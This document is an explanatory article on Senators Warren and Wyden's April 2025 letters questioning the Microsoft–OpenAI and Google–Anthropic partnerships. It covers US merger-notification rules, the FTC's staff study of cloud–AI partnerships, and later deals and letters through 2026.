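# Senators Warren and Wyden's letters on the Microsoft–OpenAI and Google–Anthropic partnerships

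## The two partnerships and the merger rules that apply to them

On 7 April 2025, Democratic US senators Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Ron Wyden of Oregon sent one letter to the chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI and another to those of Google and Anthropic. They asked what each AI company paid for computing power, whether its partner held exclusive rights to its models, and whether the two companies shared staff. In the accompanying press release, *Warren, Wyden Launch Investigation into Google, Microsoft Partnerships with AI Developers* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025), the senators voiced concern that such partnerships "circumvent our antitrust laws".

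OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are AI developers. They build large AI models, which takes more computing power than a young company can easily pay for. Microsoft and Google are cloud providers, which own data centres and rent out computing power. Microsoft invests in OpenAI and Google invests in Anthropic, and the developers spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The investments also come with licences, revenue shares and other rights, and "partnership" refers to all of these arrangements together. Neither Microsoft nor Google bought its partner outright, and both build AI models of their own.

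### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, a further sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a published decision of the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), omits the 2021 figure but gives a total of $13 billion, which leaves $2 billion for that year. Microsoft invested again in October 2024. Press reports put that sum at $750 million, which brings the total to the $13.75 billion given in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The trade publication Data Center Dynamics described the $13 billion as mainly cloud credits, meaning prepaid use of Microsoft's own machines, rather than cash. It also listed Microsoft among the investors in a $40 billion round that OpenAI had announced just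 before the senators wrote their letters.

Microsoft's money bought a capped share of OpenAI's returns rather than ordinary stock. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a for-profit subsidiary, first as a limited partnership and from 2023 as a limited liability company. Investors in the subsidiary could earn only a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything above that cap went to the nonprofit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft’s answer to OpenAI inquiry* (2023), the January 2023 deal entitled Microsoft to almost half of OpenAI's financial returns until it reached its cap. FTC staff cited a reported cap of $92 billion. A Microsoft spokesperson said at the time that the company "does not own any portion of OpenAI".

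Microsoft's voting rights were also limited. The CMA found that Microsoft could vote only on matters that protect a financial investor, and the nonprofit controlled the subsidiary's strategy and daily operations. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had let Microsoft appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements removed that right. From December 2023 to July 2024, Microsoft could send a non-voting observer to the board. In January 2024, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "We definitely don't have control" (O'Brien, 2024, *Lina Khan takes on AI with FTC inquiry into Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership*).

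The commercial terms tied the companies together more tightly than voting rights did. Microsoft held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, although OpenAI kept identical rights and the licence excluded technology related to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most work. Each company also received revenue from the other. Until January 2025, Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider. On 21 January, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would instead have a right of first refusal on new capacity, under which OpenAI had to offer it the business first and could go elsewhere for whatever Microsoft did not supply. Microsoft also agreed that OpenAI could build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. These changes allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to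 spend an initial $100 billion.

The loosening had limits. OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software calls its models, stayed exclusive to Microsoft's Azure cloud, OpenAI made a large new commitment to buy Azure services, and the main terms ran to 2030. (Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal in a later renegotiation, according to OpenAI.)

### Google and Anthropic

Google's stake in Anthropic was secret until March 2025, when the New York Times obtained Anthropic's filings in an antitrust case against Google. Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic* reports that Google owned 14 percent of the company and could not go above 15 percent. It had no voting rights, board seats or right to send a board observer. It had invested more than $3 billion and was due to invest another $750 million in September 2025 through convertible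 debt, a loan that can turn into shares.

Data Center Dynamics listed Google's investments in Anthropic as $300 million in 2022, $2 billion in 2023 and $1 billion in January 2025. FTC staff counted only $2.55 billion, based on press reports from 2023. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, which made Google's 14 percent stake worth about $8.6 billion on paper.

Anthropic used Google's cloud for some of its training and some of the work of running its models. But its "primary cloud and training partner" was Amazon, which had committed about $8 billion. Google therefore had nothing like the exclusivity over computing that Microsoft once had with OpenAI. Google also cannot have held exclusive rights to distribute Anthropic's models, since Anthropic sold them through Amazon's cloud too. Anthropic still had obligations as a customer of its investors. FTC staff wrote that all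 three partnerships they studied (Microsoft–OpenAI, Google–Anthropic and Amazon–Anthropic) reportedly included cloud spending commitments worth billions of dollars.

### Sections 7 and 8 of the Clayton Act

The main US merger law is section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914. It forbids a company from acquiring "the whole or any part" of another's stock or assets where the effect may be to substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. It sets no minimum size for the acquisition and applies even if the buyer does not gain control. In *United States v. du Pont* (1957), about four decades after du Pont bought a 23 percent stake in General Motors, the Supreme Court held that the stake violated section 7. The section exempts purchases made solely for investment, provided the holder does not use the stock, by voting or otherwise, to reduce competition.

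The merger guidelines that the FTC and the Justice Department adopted in 2023, and that the FTC chose to keep in February 2025, describe three ways a minority stake, one of less than half, can do harm. The investor may influence how the company it invests in competes. It may compete less hard, because it profits when the other company does well. Or it may learn the other company's secrets. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) relied on the same guidelines in a letter to the two agencies about start-up deals.

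Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, and a plaintiff need not show that the overlap did any harm. The section exempts small companies and pairs of companies whose competing sales are trivial. If two companies that already share a director become competitors, the director has a year to leave one of them.

### Premerger notification and what it misses

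Section 7 is much easier to enforce before a deal closes than after. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 therefore requires the parties to certain large acquisitions to report them to the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, normally 30 days, before closing. The wait is longer if an agency asks for more documents. HSF Kramer's law firm guide *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) describes the purpose of this early review as sparing the agencies from having to "unscramble the eggs".

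From 21 February 2025, the duty to report began at a deal value of $126.4 million. For deals worth up to $505.8 million, the duty applied only if the parties themselves were also of a certain size. The threshold rises most years, and every investment described above was well over the one in force at the time.

Besides meeting the value test, a deal must be a purchase of voting securities, assets, or control of an unincorporated business for the Act to cover it.

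The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act defines voting securities as those that let the holder vote for directors, now or after conversion, so a buyer can spend any amount on permanently non-voting stock without filing. Convertible securities do count as voting securities, but rule 802.31 exempts their purchase. The duty to file arises later, if the holder converts them into voting shares. Plain loans are also exempt.

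Partnerships and limited liability companies have a separate test. An investor in one of these must file only if the purchase gives it control, which the rules define as a right to at least 50 percent of the profits, or of the assets if the business dissolves, regardless of voting rights. In an example from the rules the FTC (2010) published, two companies form a partnership and take half each. Both acquire control, so both must check whether an exemption applies, and one of them must file. If each took 49 percent instead, neither would have to file.

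The other gap in the merger rules is licensing. The FTC office that runs the merger notification system has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset, whatever its price, and hiring people is not an acquisition.

Large deals fairly often go unreported for these reasons. The FTC reviewed unreported acquisitions by Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft between 2010 and 2019 and counted 616, of which 94 were above the size threshold. An unreported billion-dollar deal is therefore not in itself evidence of trickery.

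Under 16 CFR 801.90, if the parties use a structure for the purpose of avoiding the duty to file, the agencies disregard it and apply the Act to the substance of the deal. In one of the rule's examples, a buyer acquires a chain of twenty hardware stores through five contracts on five successive days, each just small enough to avoid the filing requirement. The FTC would treat the five contracts as one sale.

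A real case came closer to the AI deals. In March 2016 Canon paid Toshiba $6.1 billion for a single non-voting share in Toshiba's medical business, plus options on its ordinary shares, while a shell company held the voting shares. Canon exercised the options that December, after filing and obtaining clearance. The agencies argued that Canon had really owned the business since March, because it alone stood to gain or lose from it, and the two companies paid $2.5 million each to settle. FTC staff later said the test is whether the benefit the parties wanted from the structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba genuinely wanted to book the money before its financial year ended, but it could do so only if the filing came late. HSF Kramer thinks the line is less clear, and argues that a deal with real economic substance should not fall under the rule without some sign of subterfuge.

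### The two deals under these rules

Microsoft's January 2023 investment in OpenAI is publicly known to have been $10 billion for an interest in a limited liability company. It therefore required a filing only if it gave Microsoft a right to half of the profits or half of the assets on dissolution. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose story the Los Angeles Times carried, that Microsoft did not report the investment because it did not amount to control under US law. The same person said that acquisitions of non-corporate entities are not reported, regardless of value. That is too broad, because an acquisition that gives the buyer a right to half of the profits or assets can require a filing.

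That Microsoft stayed below the 50 percent line is an inference. "Almost half" of the returns would be just under it, but Semafor reported in January 2023, while the deal was still under negotiation, that Microsoft would take 75 percent of profits until it had recovered its money and would hold 49 percent afterwards. If the final contract included those terms, the profits test alone would have pointed towards a filing. When the split changes over time, lawyers commonly use the share of assets on dissolution instead, and Microsoft's share is not public.

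An exclusive licence can count as an asset. Outside the drug industry, though, the FTC's premerger office has traditionally treated a licence as exclusive only if it shuts out everyone, including the owner. OpenAI kept the same rights that it gave Microsoft in their exclusive licence, so that licence probably did not qualify.

Google's case is simpler. Anthropic is a corporation, so the question is whether Google bought voting securities, and according to court filings, Google had no votes. Google could therefore buy its 14 percent without filing, though no agency has publicly confirmed this. The $750 million of convertible debt would be exempt when Google bought it, and a later conversion would require a filing only if Google received voting shares. Whether Google filed anyway is unknown because filings are confidential under the Act.

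The public evidence weighs against using rule 801.90 on the Microsoft deal. OpenAI had adopted its capped-profit form by 2019, and people familiar with the 2023 deal attributed its unusual terms to that form, which is a reason unrelated to filing. Microsoft's executives did worry that a board seat or an observer might attract regulators, but that was in late 2023, long after the investment was agreed. Google's motives for taking shares without votes are not public. Even so, looking past form to substance does not obviously help an agency here. Canon had a fixed path to full ownership and carried the whole risk of the business from the first day, whereas Google held a capped minority stake.

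Section 8 is relevant only to Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. FTC staff noted that one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. That person was Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023. The overlap is public fact, but the senators' assertion that it was unlawful is an inference that depends on when the two companies became competitors and how much competing revenue OpenAI had before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Microsoft's later observer on OpenAI's board was neither a director nor an officer, so the wording of section 8 did not cover that role.

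None of this settles whether the partnerships are lawful. Under the HSR Act, an agency's failure to act does not bar a later case, and the agencies regularly challenge deals that the parties did not have to report. Google's stake is plainly "any part" of Anthropic's stock under section 7 of the Clayton Act. Microsoft could argue that a capped right to profits is not stock, but courts have treated exclusive licences as assets under section 7. The Sherman Act, which covers agreements that restrain trade, applies to exclusivity terms even without an acquisition.

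An agency would find it harder to prove harm. Google keeps all the profit from a customer who stays with its own models and has only a 14 percent interest in what that customer is worth to Anthropic, so the stake only slightly weakens its reason to compete. The agency would have a stronger case against Microsoft because of its larger share of returns and its hold over OpenAI's computing supply, although the changes of January 2025 had already reduced that hold.

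## The letters of April 2025 and the companies' answers

### How the senators came to write to the companies

Warren and Wyden raised AI deals with the antitrust agencies nine months before they wrote to the companies. On 11 July 2024, they and Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, wrote to Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, and Jonathan Kanter, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. In the letter, which Senator Ron Wyden's office (2024) published, they asked the FTC to investigate Amazon's recent deal with Adept, a start-up whose AI turned written instructions into actions on a computer. Amazon reportedly hired nearly two-thirds of Adept's staff, including its chief executive, and licensed its models and datasets. Adept continued as a separate company with its remaining staff.

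The senators called this a reverse acqui-hire, in which a large company hires a start-up's employees and licenses its technology without buying the company. In an ordinary acqui-hire, the large company buys the start-up, mainly to get its employees. Their other example was Inflection, a rival of OpenAI. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's 70 employees, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and paid about $650 million for access to its models.

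The senators wrote that Amazon's approach let it avoid "required filing processes". This assumes that a filing was required, which was in dispute, since neither hiring a team nor taking a non-exclusive licence triggers premerger notification. Their argument about conflicts of interest was better. Amazon had already put $4 billion into Anthropic, which competed with Adept to build general-purpose models, and Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor. Each cloud provider then absorbed the team of another AI developer.

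In their July 2024 letter, the senators cited OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence of concentration. By their figures, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 70 percent of the cloud market. The three best-funded generative AI start-ups at the end of 2023 (OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection) each had at least one of these companies as a primary investor. Such a start-up rents its computing power from a company that also competes with it. The senators added that a bias in one widely used model could spread to thousands of applications built on it, and they asked the agencies not to burden open-source developers.

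Both letters to the companies date from 7 April 2025. Some accounts place them in December 2024, possibly through confusion with the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act, which Warren and Eric Schmitt, a Republican from Missouri, introduced on 5 December 2024. The bill would have required the Department of Defense to prioritize competition and resilience when buying cloud services and AI tools. It did not address investments between companies.

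By then FTC staff had published their January 2025 report on the partnerships, and the senators quoted it. They addressed one letter to Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and the other to Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They wanted answers by 21 April on four subjects:

- how much the AI developer had paid its cloud provider for computing power
- whether the cloud provider had exclusive rights to license the developer's models
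- whether the two companies shared staff
- whether the cloud provider planned to acquire its partner.

The deadline had no legal force. Warren and Wyden were the ranking Democrats on the Senate banking and finance committees, as Jody Godoy of Reuters noted, but their party was in the minority and neither could issue a subpoena alone.

The senators did not write to Amazon, although it was Anthropic's main cloud provider and had committed more than twice as much money to the company as Google had invested. They had made Amazon their chief target nine months earlier, and they gave no reason in their press release for leaving it out. The omission weakened the inquiry because even a full answer about Anthropic's payments to Google would not have covered its payments to Amazon, which were probably larger.

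### Which claims fit which partnership

The press release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office describes practices across the industry, often without linking them to a particular pair of companies. Several of the claims fit Microsoft and OpenAI much better than Google and Anthropic, and some fit neither pair.

The letters' broadest warning is that partnerships can act as de facto mergers, combining two companies' talent, information and resources without the review that a merger would get. The senators attributed this warning to the FTC and the Justice Department. In April 2025 Microsoft had a large share of OpenAI's returns and an exclusive licence to its technology, both of which a buyer would have wanted, but it did not have the power to run the company. Google's stake in Anthropic was small and carried no votes, and Anthropic sold models that competed with Google's, so their partnership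 was far from a merger. Inflection is a better example of a de facto merger, because Microsoft hired most of the people who had made Inflection a competitor.

The absence of a merger filing is weak evidence of a plan to avoid review. In *Cloud service-AI partnerships* (2025), Weber and Levesque, two antitrust lawyers, write that Google and Amazon invested in Anthropic through convertible notes, which need no filing until they convert. Start-ups of all kinds raise money this way, so the notes are as consistent with ordinary venture finance as with such a plan.

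The senators wrote that some cloud providers hire a developer's best people and obtain an exclusive licence to its technology, "effectively swallowing the start-up". Neither partnership matched that description. Microsoft had an exclusive licence from OpenAI but had not taken its staff. Microsoft came close in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and Microsoft offered jobs to him and any employee who wanted to follow, but Altman returned to OpenAI within days. Microsoft did take Inflection's staff, though its licence from that company was reportedly non-exclusive. Google hired the co-founders of the start-up Character.AI in August 2024 and licensed its technology, but Google's partnership with Anthropic involved no comparable hiring.

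The senators also listed computing capacity among the things cloud providers obtain from AI developers. In these partnerships, the cloud providers supply it to the developers, whose need for it gives the providers much of their bargaining power.

The claim about control over business decisions is somewhat persuasive for Microsoft. OpenAI could not easily have changed its computing supplier or its sales channels without Microsoft's agreement, and both are important commercial decisions even if Microsoft had no vote on them. There is little public evidence for the claim in Google's case. Godoy reported that FTC staff had found that at least one developer gave its cloud provider advance notice of important decisions, but the staff withheld the companies' names, so the finding is not evidence against Google in particular.

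The senators' most serious accusation was that people had sat on the boards of a cloud provider and an AI developer at the same time, "in a blatant violation of U.S. antitrust law". Of the two pairs, only Microsoft and OpenAI had shared a director, Reid Hoffman, and he had left OpenAI's board two years before the letters. Whether the overlap was illegal depends on how far the companies competed while he held both seats, which the press release does not cover.

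Lock-in can come from contracts or from engineering. A developer that has promised to spend billions with one cloud provider loses money by leaving early, and software tuned to one provider's machines needs rewriting for another's. The lock-in claim applied closely to OpenAI until January 2025, when Microsoft stopped being its only cloud provider, and partly afterwards. Anthropic already divided its work between Amazon and Google. It had some of this engineering work to do because both companies supply chips of their own design, but a customer that runs on two clouds has already done much of the work needed to be able to switch.

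The senators' last claim is a prediction that the partnerships will lead to higher prices and fewer choices. They wrote that partnerships "if left unchecked, may accelerate consolidation", but gave no price figures in the press release. Prices could rise if a locked-in developer overpaid for computing and passed the cost on, or if a cloud provider competed less hard against a company whose profits it shared. Either is plausible for Microsoft and OpenAI. An agency would need the contract prices and evidence of how each company set its own prices to test the claim, so the question about payments was the most useful one the senators asked.

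### The companies' replies and their case for independence

Microsoft declined to comment on the letters, according to The Hill's *Democrats demand information from Microsoft, Google on AI deals*, and the other three companies did not immediately respond. It is unclear whether any of the four later answered in writing. The senators cited both letters in February 2026 without citing a reply to either, but companies often answer such letters privately, and senators need not publish the replies.

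The companies had already defended the partnerships in public. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Nadella argued that working with OpenAI was less anticompetitive than building the same technology alone would have been (Fortune, 2024). Microsoft could have tried to build it alone, since Google had set up its own AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2011 and later bought another, DeepMind.

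Nadella's comparison is fair if OpenAI would have struggled to find the money elsewhere, because Microsoft's investment then kept an extra competitor in the market. The comparison is weaker if Amazon, Google or a group of ordinary investors would have provided the money on looser terms. Microsoft was also soon building a rival capability while backing OpenAI. Two months after Nadella spoke, it hired Inflection's team and put Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI products.

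Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in the same week that the senators wrote to the agencies about Adept. It had taken the seat after Altman's dismissal and return. In its letter to OpenAI, which CBS News quoted, Microsoft said it had seen "significant progress by the newly formed board" and no longer thought its limited role necessary. OpenAI thanked Microsoft for its confidence and said it looked forward to continuing the partnership. Neither statement mentioned antitrust, although the FTC and the CMA were both looking at the partnership. The withdrawal removed one way for Microsoft to learn of OpenAI's plans but did not change the licence or the cloud contract.

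Google and Anthropic defended their partnership in 2024, when the CMA was examining it. Anthropic described itself as an independent company whose investors did not limit its freedom to work with others. Google said that Anthropic used several cloud providers and that it did not demand exclusive rights to Anthropic's technology. Public information about the deal supports both statements. Neither statement covers the spending commitments, which can tie a company to its investor even without exclusivity.

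### What later became public

#### Payments for computing

In October 2025, six months after the letters, OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Microsoft's Azure cloud, roughly eighteen times what Microsoft had reportedly invested in it by the time of the letters. The senators had asked what OpenAI had already paid and whether it paid more or less than other customers. The commitment covers future spending, so it leaves both questions unanswered.

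Anthropic expanded its purchases from Google in the same month. It said the agreement would give it well over a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2026, using TPUs, the AI chips Google designs (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The deal made Google a much more important supplier than when the senators wrote, and gave Anthropic more reason to fit its software to Google's hardware.

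In a later letter to OpenAI, Warren criticised "circular spending arrangements", in which a supplier invests in a customer and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. By then she worried less about competition than about debt. She feared that OpenAI's interconnected deals could endanger the wider economy and that the company was preparing to seek government guarantees.

Warren put similar questions to Anthropic on 27 October 2026, as the company prepared to list on the Nasdaq. Yang (2026) reported in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*, published on the Chinese technology site DoNews, that she asked about investment, computing purchases and revenue ties between Anthropic and large technology companies. She also asked which spending commitments Anthropic could not cancel, and how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing links to it. The deadline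 for answers was 3 November.

These questions are better aimed than the 2025 ones. Total computing payments show how much a developer depends on its cloud provider, but only a revenue breakdown can show how much of its apparent success comes from its own investors. Warren also had more leverage this time, because a company selling shares to the public must disclose its material risks and commitments whether or not it answers a senator.

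#### Exclusive rights to the models

Microsoft's exclusivity with OpenAI was in force when the senators asked about it, and it lasted another year. The October 2025 agreement kept OpenAI's API exclusive to Azure, but in April 2026 Microsoft lost its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. The two companies negotiated that change without an order from any antitrust authority. It removed one of the strongest grounds for treating the partnership as a disguised merger, though OpenAI's commitment to spend $250 billion on Azure will tie the companies together for years.

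Anthropic's models always had more than one seller. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and to offer its models to Azure customers, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity. Anthropic then had Amazon, Google and Microsoft as both investors and suppliers. None of them can easily dictate terms to Anthropic, because it can turn to the other two. But all three now gain when Anthropic does well, and they also sell AI models or services that compete with it. Letters about one pair of companies at a time were unlikely to cover this overlap.

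#### Shared staff

This question has produced the least public information. The known board-level links between Microsoft and OpenAI had ended before the senators wrote. Links between engineers are harder to trace, because a cloud provider's staff may work closely with a developer's to get a model running on new machines, and they can learn a good deal about the model without changing employer.

#### Plans to acquire

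Both cloud providers have increased their financial interest in their partners without buying them. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft exchanged its capped share of returns for a stake of roughly 27 percent.

Under OpenAI's new corporate form, Microsoft can no longer argue that it holds no stock for the purposes of section 7 of the Clayton Act. The 50 percent test for limited liability companies also no longer applies to Microsoft's future investments in OpenAI, and a large purchase of voting shares normally requires a filing even if the buyer ends up with a small percentage. The agencies can therefore review or challenge Microsoft's stake more easily than they could when the senators complained of a gap in the law.

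In April 2026, Google announced a plan to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, more than ten times what it had invested by the time of the letters. Whether that takes Google past the 15 percent ceiling on its stake depends on the share price and on whether the ceiling still applies. A stock market listing would make a quiet takeover harder, since Anthropic would have public shareholders and Google would have to disclose a large holding of voting shares, but Google could still make an open bid.

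### The letter of February 2026

On 4 February 2026, Warren, Wyden and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut returned to reverse acqui-hires in a letter to the FTC and the Justice Department. They described three new deals as de facto mergers (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026). Meta had paid more than $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Google had paid $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, and to hire its leaders and research staff. Nvidia had agreed to a $20 billion licence with the chip designer Groq and hired its founder.

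Scale AI provides the senators' best evidence that a minority stake can damage competition. Meta's stake was large enough to make rivals stop trusting Scale with their data. Google, which had been Scale's largest customer, and many others cut ties after the deal because they saw Scale as part of Meta. Within weeks, Scale laid off 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors.

The senators cited their April 2025 letters as an earlier case of lawmakers calling out partnerships "that appear designed to skirt antitrust laws". The comparison is limited because Windsurf's case raises much stronger concerns about lost independence than either of the partnerships they had written about the year before. Windsurf lost its chief executive and research team to Google, and another company bought what remained. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their leaders, went on developing their own models and found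 new suppliers and investors.

They also overstated the reach of the federal rule against avoidance devices, 16 CFR 801.90, by quoting it with "antitrust law" in brackets in place of its references to the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. The rule covers only the duty to notify and wait. If the agencies found that Nvidia had structured its deal to avoid that duty, they could seek penalties for the missing filing, but they would still have to prove harm to competition to undo the deal under section 7.

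Groq did not file its licensing agreement for antitrust review, the Miami Herald reported, even though most of its software engineers and hardware designers moved to Nvidia. The FTC's new chair, Andrew Ferguson, had announced on 16 January 2026 that the agency would look into such deals. The senators asked Ferguson and Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, to block or reverse any deals that broke the law.

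## What the FTC and the Justice Department examined

### The FTC's study of three partnerships

The FTC began examining the partnerships more than a year before the senators wrote to the companies. On 25 January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information about the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand answers for a market study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies sent material until September 2024. On 17 January 2025 the FTC announced that its five commissioners had voted unanimously to let the agency's technology staff publish a report.

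The orders covered the contracts, each company's reasons for its deal, its influence over its partner's decisions, and any analysis of competition that senior managers had seen. The 6(b) study is therefore good evidence of what the contracts contain and what executives wrote to each other, but much poorer evidence of how the deals affected anyone else, because staff sent no orders to rival developers, smaller cloud providers or customers. FTC staff wrote that measuring the effect on competition was beyond the scope of their report, and that they had not assessed whether anyone had acted illegally.

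The FTC must protect trade secrets and sensitive commercial information, so staff redacted many passages of the report and often wrote only that "at least one" partnership contained a given term. Such a finding may concern Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, which the senators' letters did not cover.

### What the contracts contained

FTC staff wrote in a blog post that investments in the three partnerships totaled more than $20 billion. The separate figures come from press reports and company statements, not from the confidential documents.

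| Partnership | Reported investment | Developer's reported commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

By these figures, Anthropic had promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. It had promised to spend $4 billion with Amazon, the same amount as Amazon's first investment. That figure excludes anything Anthropic promised in return for Amazon's second $4 billion.

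FTC staff called this pattern circular spending, a phrase Warren later used too. A provider risks less than the announced amount because much of the money comes back as payment for computing. One provider wrote that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the machines it had built or use them itself. Another company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and its cloud contract, but staff found signs in several companies' documents that the companies saw the two as linked. One provider's list of strategic reasons for its partnership began with a large cloud commitment.

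Press reports also described revenue sharing in all three partnerships, including a share for the cloud provider when the developer sold access to its models directly. Staff found support for revenue sharing in the companies' own documents. A provider with such a right earns money even when a customer bypasses its cloud. Some companies recognised in internal documents that the provider might buy its partner outright, though others were less receptive to the idea.

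The cloud providers' rights to influence the developers varied. At least one partnership allowed the provider's senior executives to consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Advance notice is much weaker than a veto, but it gives an investor time to object or to change its own plans before the rest of the market learns of the decision.

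More than one partnership limited the developer's freedom to share the partnership's benefits with other cloud providers. In at least one, the models the developer offered on its partner's cloud had to be as good as those it sold directly. It could not release a new model through its own API first, or attract customers to that API with a substantially better model. Such a term protects the cloud service's customers from getting an inferior product, but it also removes the developer's best means of winning those customers for itself.

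### From contract terms to possible harm

#### Computing power and talent

A cloud provider that profits from one developer has a reason to favour it when computing capacity is scarce. It could turn away that developer's rivals, or offer them worse terms, and accept the lost cloud revenue because its stake in the developer would gain value. FTC staff also described how competing cloud providers lose a very large customer, and may struggle to grow, if a developer can buy only from its investor.

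There was good evidence that GPUs, the chips most widely used for AI, were scarce. In 2023 one of the cloud providers wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of GPU capacity. Late that year, developers told reporters that they waited months to rent GPUs. Microsoft and Amazon acknowledged shortages in 2024.

None of this shows that a provider withheld machines from rival developers to help its partner. A provider with no stake in any developer would also prefer large customers on long contracts. In another internal document, a provider complained that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of its GPUs at steep discounts, which it thought encouraged hoarding. The complaint seems to reflect annoyance with those customers more than a plan to deny GPUs to smaller ones. To show withholding, an agency would need a case in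 which a provider refused a rival developer a deal it would otherwise have made, and staff had not asked the rivals.

The argument about talent is supported by less evidence. Staff found that at least one partnership provided for exchanges of employees, but their examples of scarce experts moving to cloud providers were the Inflection, Character.ai and Adept deals, which were outside the study.

#### Switching costs

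Lock-in, whether by contract or by engineering, would weaken the developer's bargaining position. A developer that cannot credibly threaten to leave its cloud provider may pay more or get worse service, and rival providers have less chance of winning its business.

Moving to another cloud takes time. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's Azure cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still doing so in December 2020. Amazon and Google also design AI chips that customers can use only on their clouds, so a developer that has built around those chips must change chips as well if it leaves. Fees for taking data out of a cloud could add to the cost.

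The evidence that these costs exist is strong, because much of it comes from contracts and public technical records. Whether they harm competition is less certain. Large customers of any cloud face some of them, and staff could not tell whether the developers could have obtained the same money and machines on looser terms. Four days after the report came out, Microsoft announced that it would no longer be OpenAI's only cloud provider, which had been the best-known example of exclusivity. OpenAI evidently had some bargaining power, though it needed Microsoft's agreement to make the change.

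#### Sensitive information

Staff had the most direct evidence about information sharing between partners. At least one cloud provider could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. One company described embedded employees, who work inside the partner's teams, as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one provider had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them.

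Some providers wanted this knowledge to compete. One described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was good enough. Another company wrote about the risk of cloud providers cloning their partners' research. Most of these passages are anonymous, but in November 2023 Satya Nadella said publicly that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation".

A provider could use such knowledge to copy its partner's work at a fraction of the cost, and a developer that expects this has less reason to invest in new work. The two companies could also learn enough about each other's prices and plans to compete less aggressively. A reasonable reply to both concerns is that a cloud provider that learns to build better models gives customers another choice, and that the developer accepted the exchange to get computing power it could not otherwise afford.

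The documents show that information passed between the partners and that at least one cloud provider meant to use it, but they include no known case of a provider using a partner's secrets to undercut that partner. Staff suggested finding out what cloud providers without such partnerships already know, since every provider learns something from its customers' usage.

### What Ferguson and Holyoak accepted

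The commissioners voted unanimously to publish the report but disagreed about its fifth section, in which staff set out these three concerns. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, accepted the account of the contracts and thought that Congress, state officials and the public deserved to see it, but he rejected the section on possible harms. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he argued that a study of three deals, finished within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even about the partnerships. He told readers to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

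He objected to the evidence, but he did not consider the partnerships harmless. He warned the FTC against rushing to regulate AI, but also wanted it to prevent large technology companies from controlling AI developers to weaken a competitive threat. His criticism is strong against the argument about talent, which depended on deals outside the study, but weaker against the concern about sensitive information, for which staff quoted the companies' own plans.

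Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican, joined each other's statements. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, wrote that the report left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play a significant part in shaping AI markets. She suggested that future work might examine whether contracts between such companies restrict free speech in consumer products, an issue that has little to do with the three concerns staff had raised.

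Donald Trump took office three days after the report came out and made Ferguson chair of the FTC. Ferguson had already said that the agency had too little evidence to show harm, and he now decided what to do with that evidence.

### The wider investigation of Microsoft

Neither the FTC nor the Justice Department has challenged the Microsoft–OpenAI or the Google–Anthropic partnership in court. The closest the FTC has publicly come is an investigation of Microsoft, which covers much more than OpenAI.

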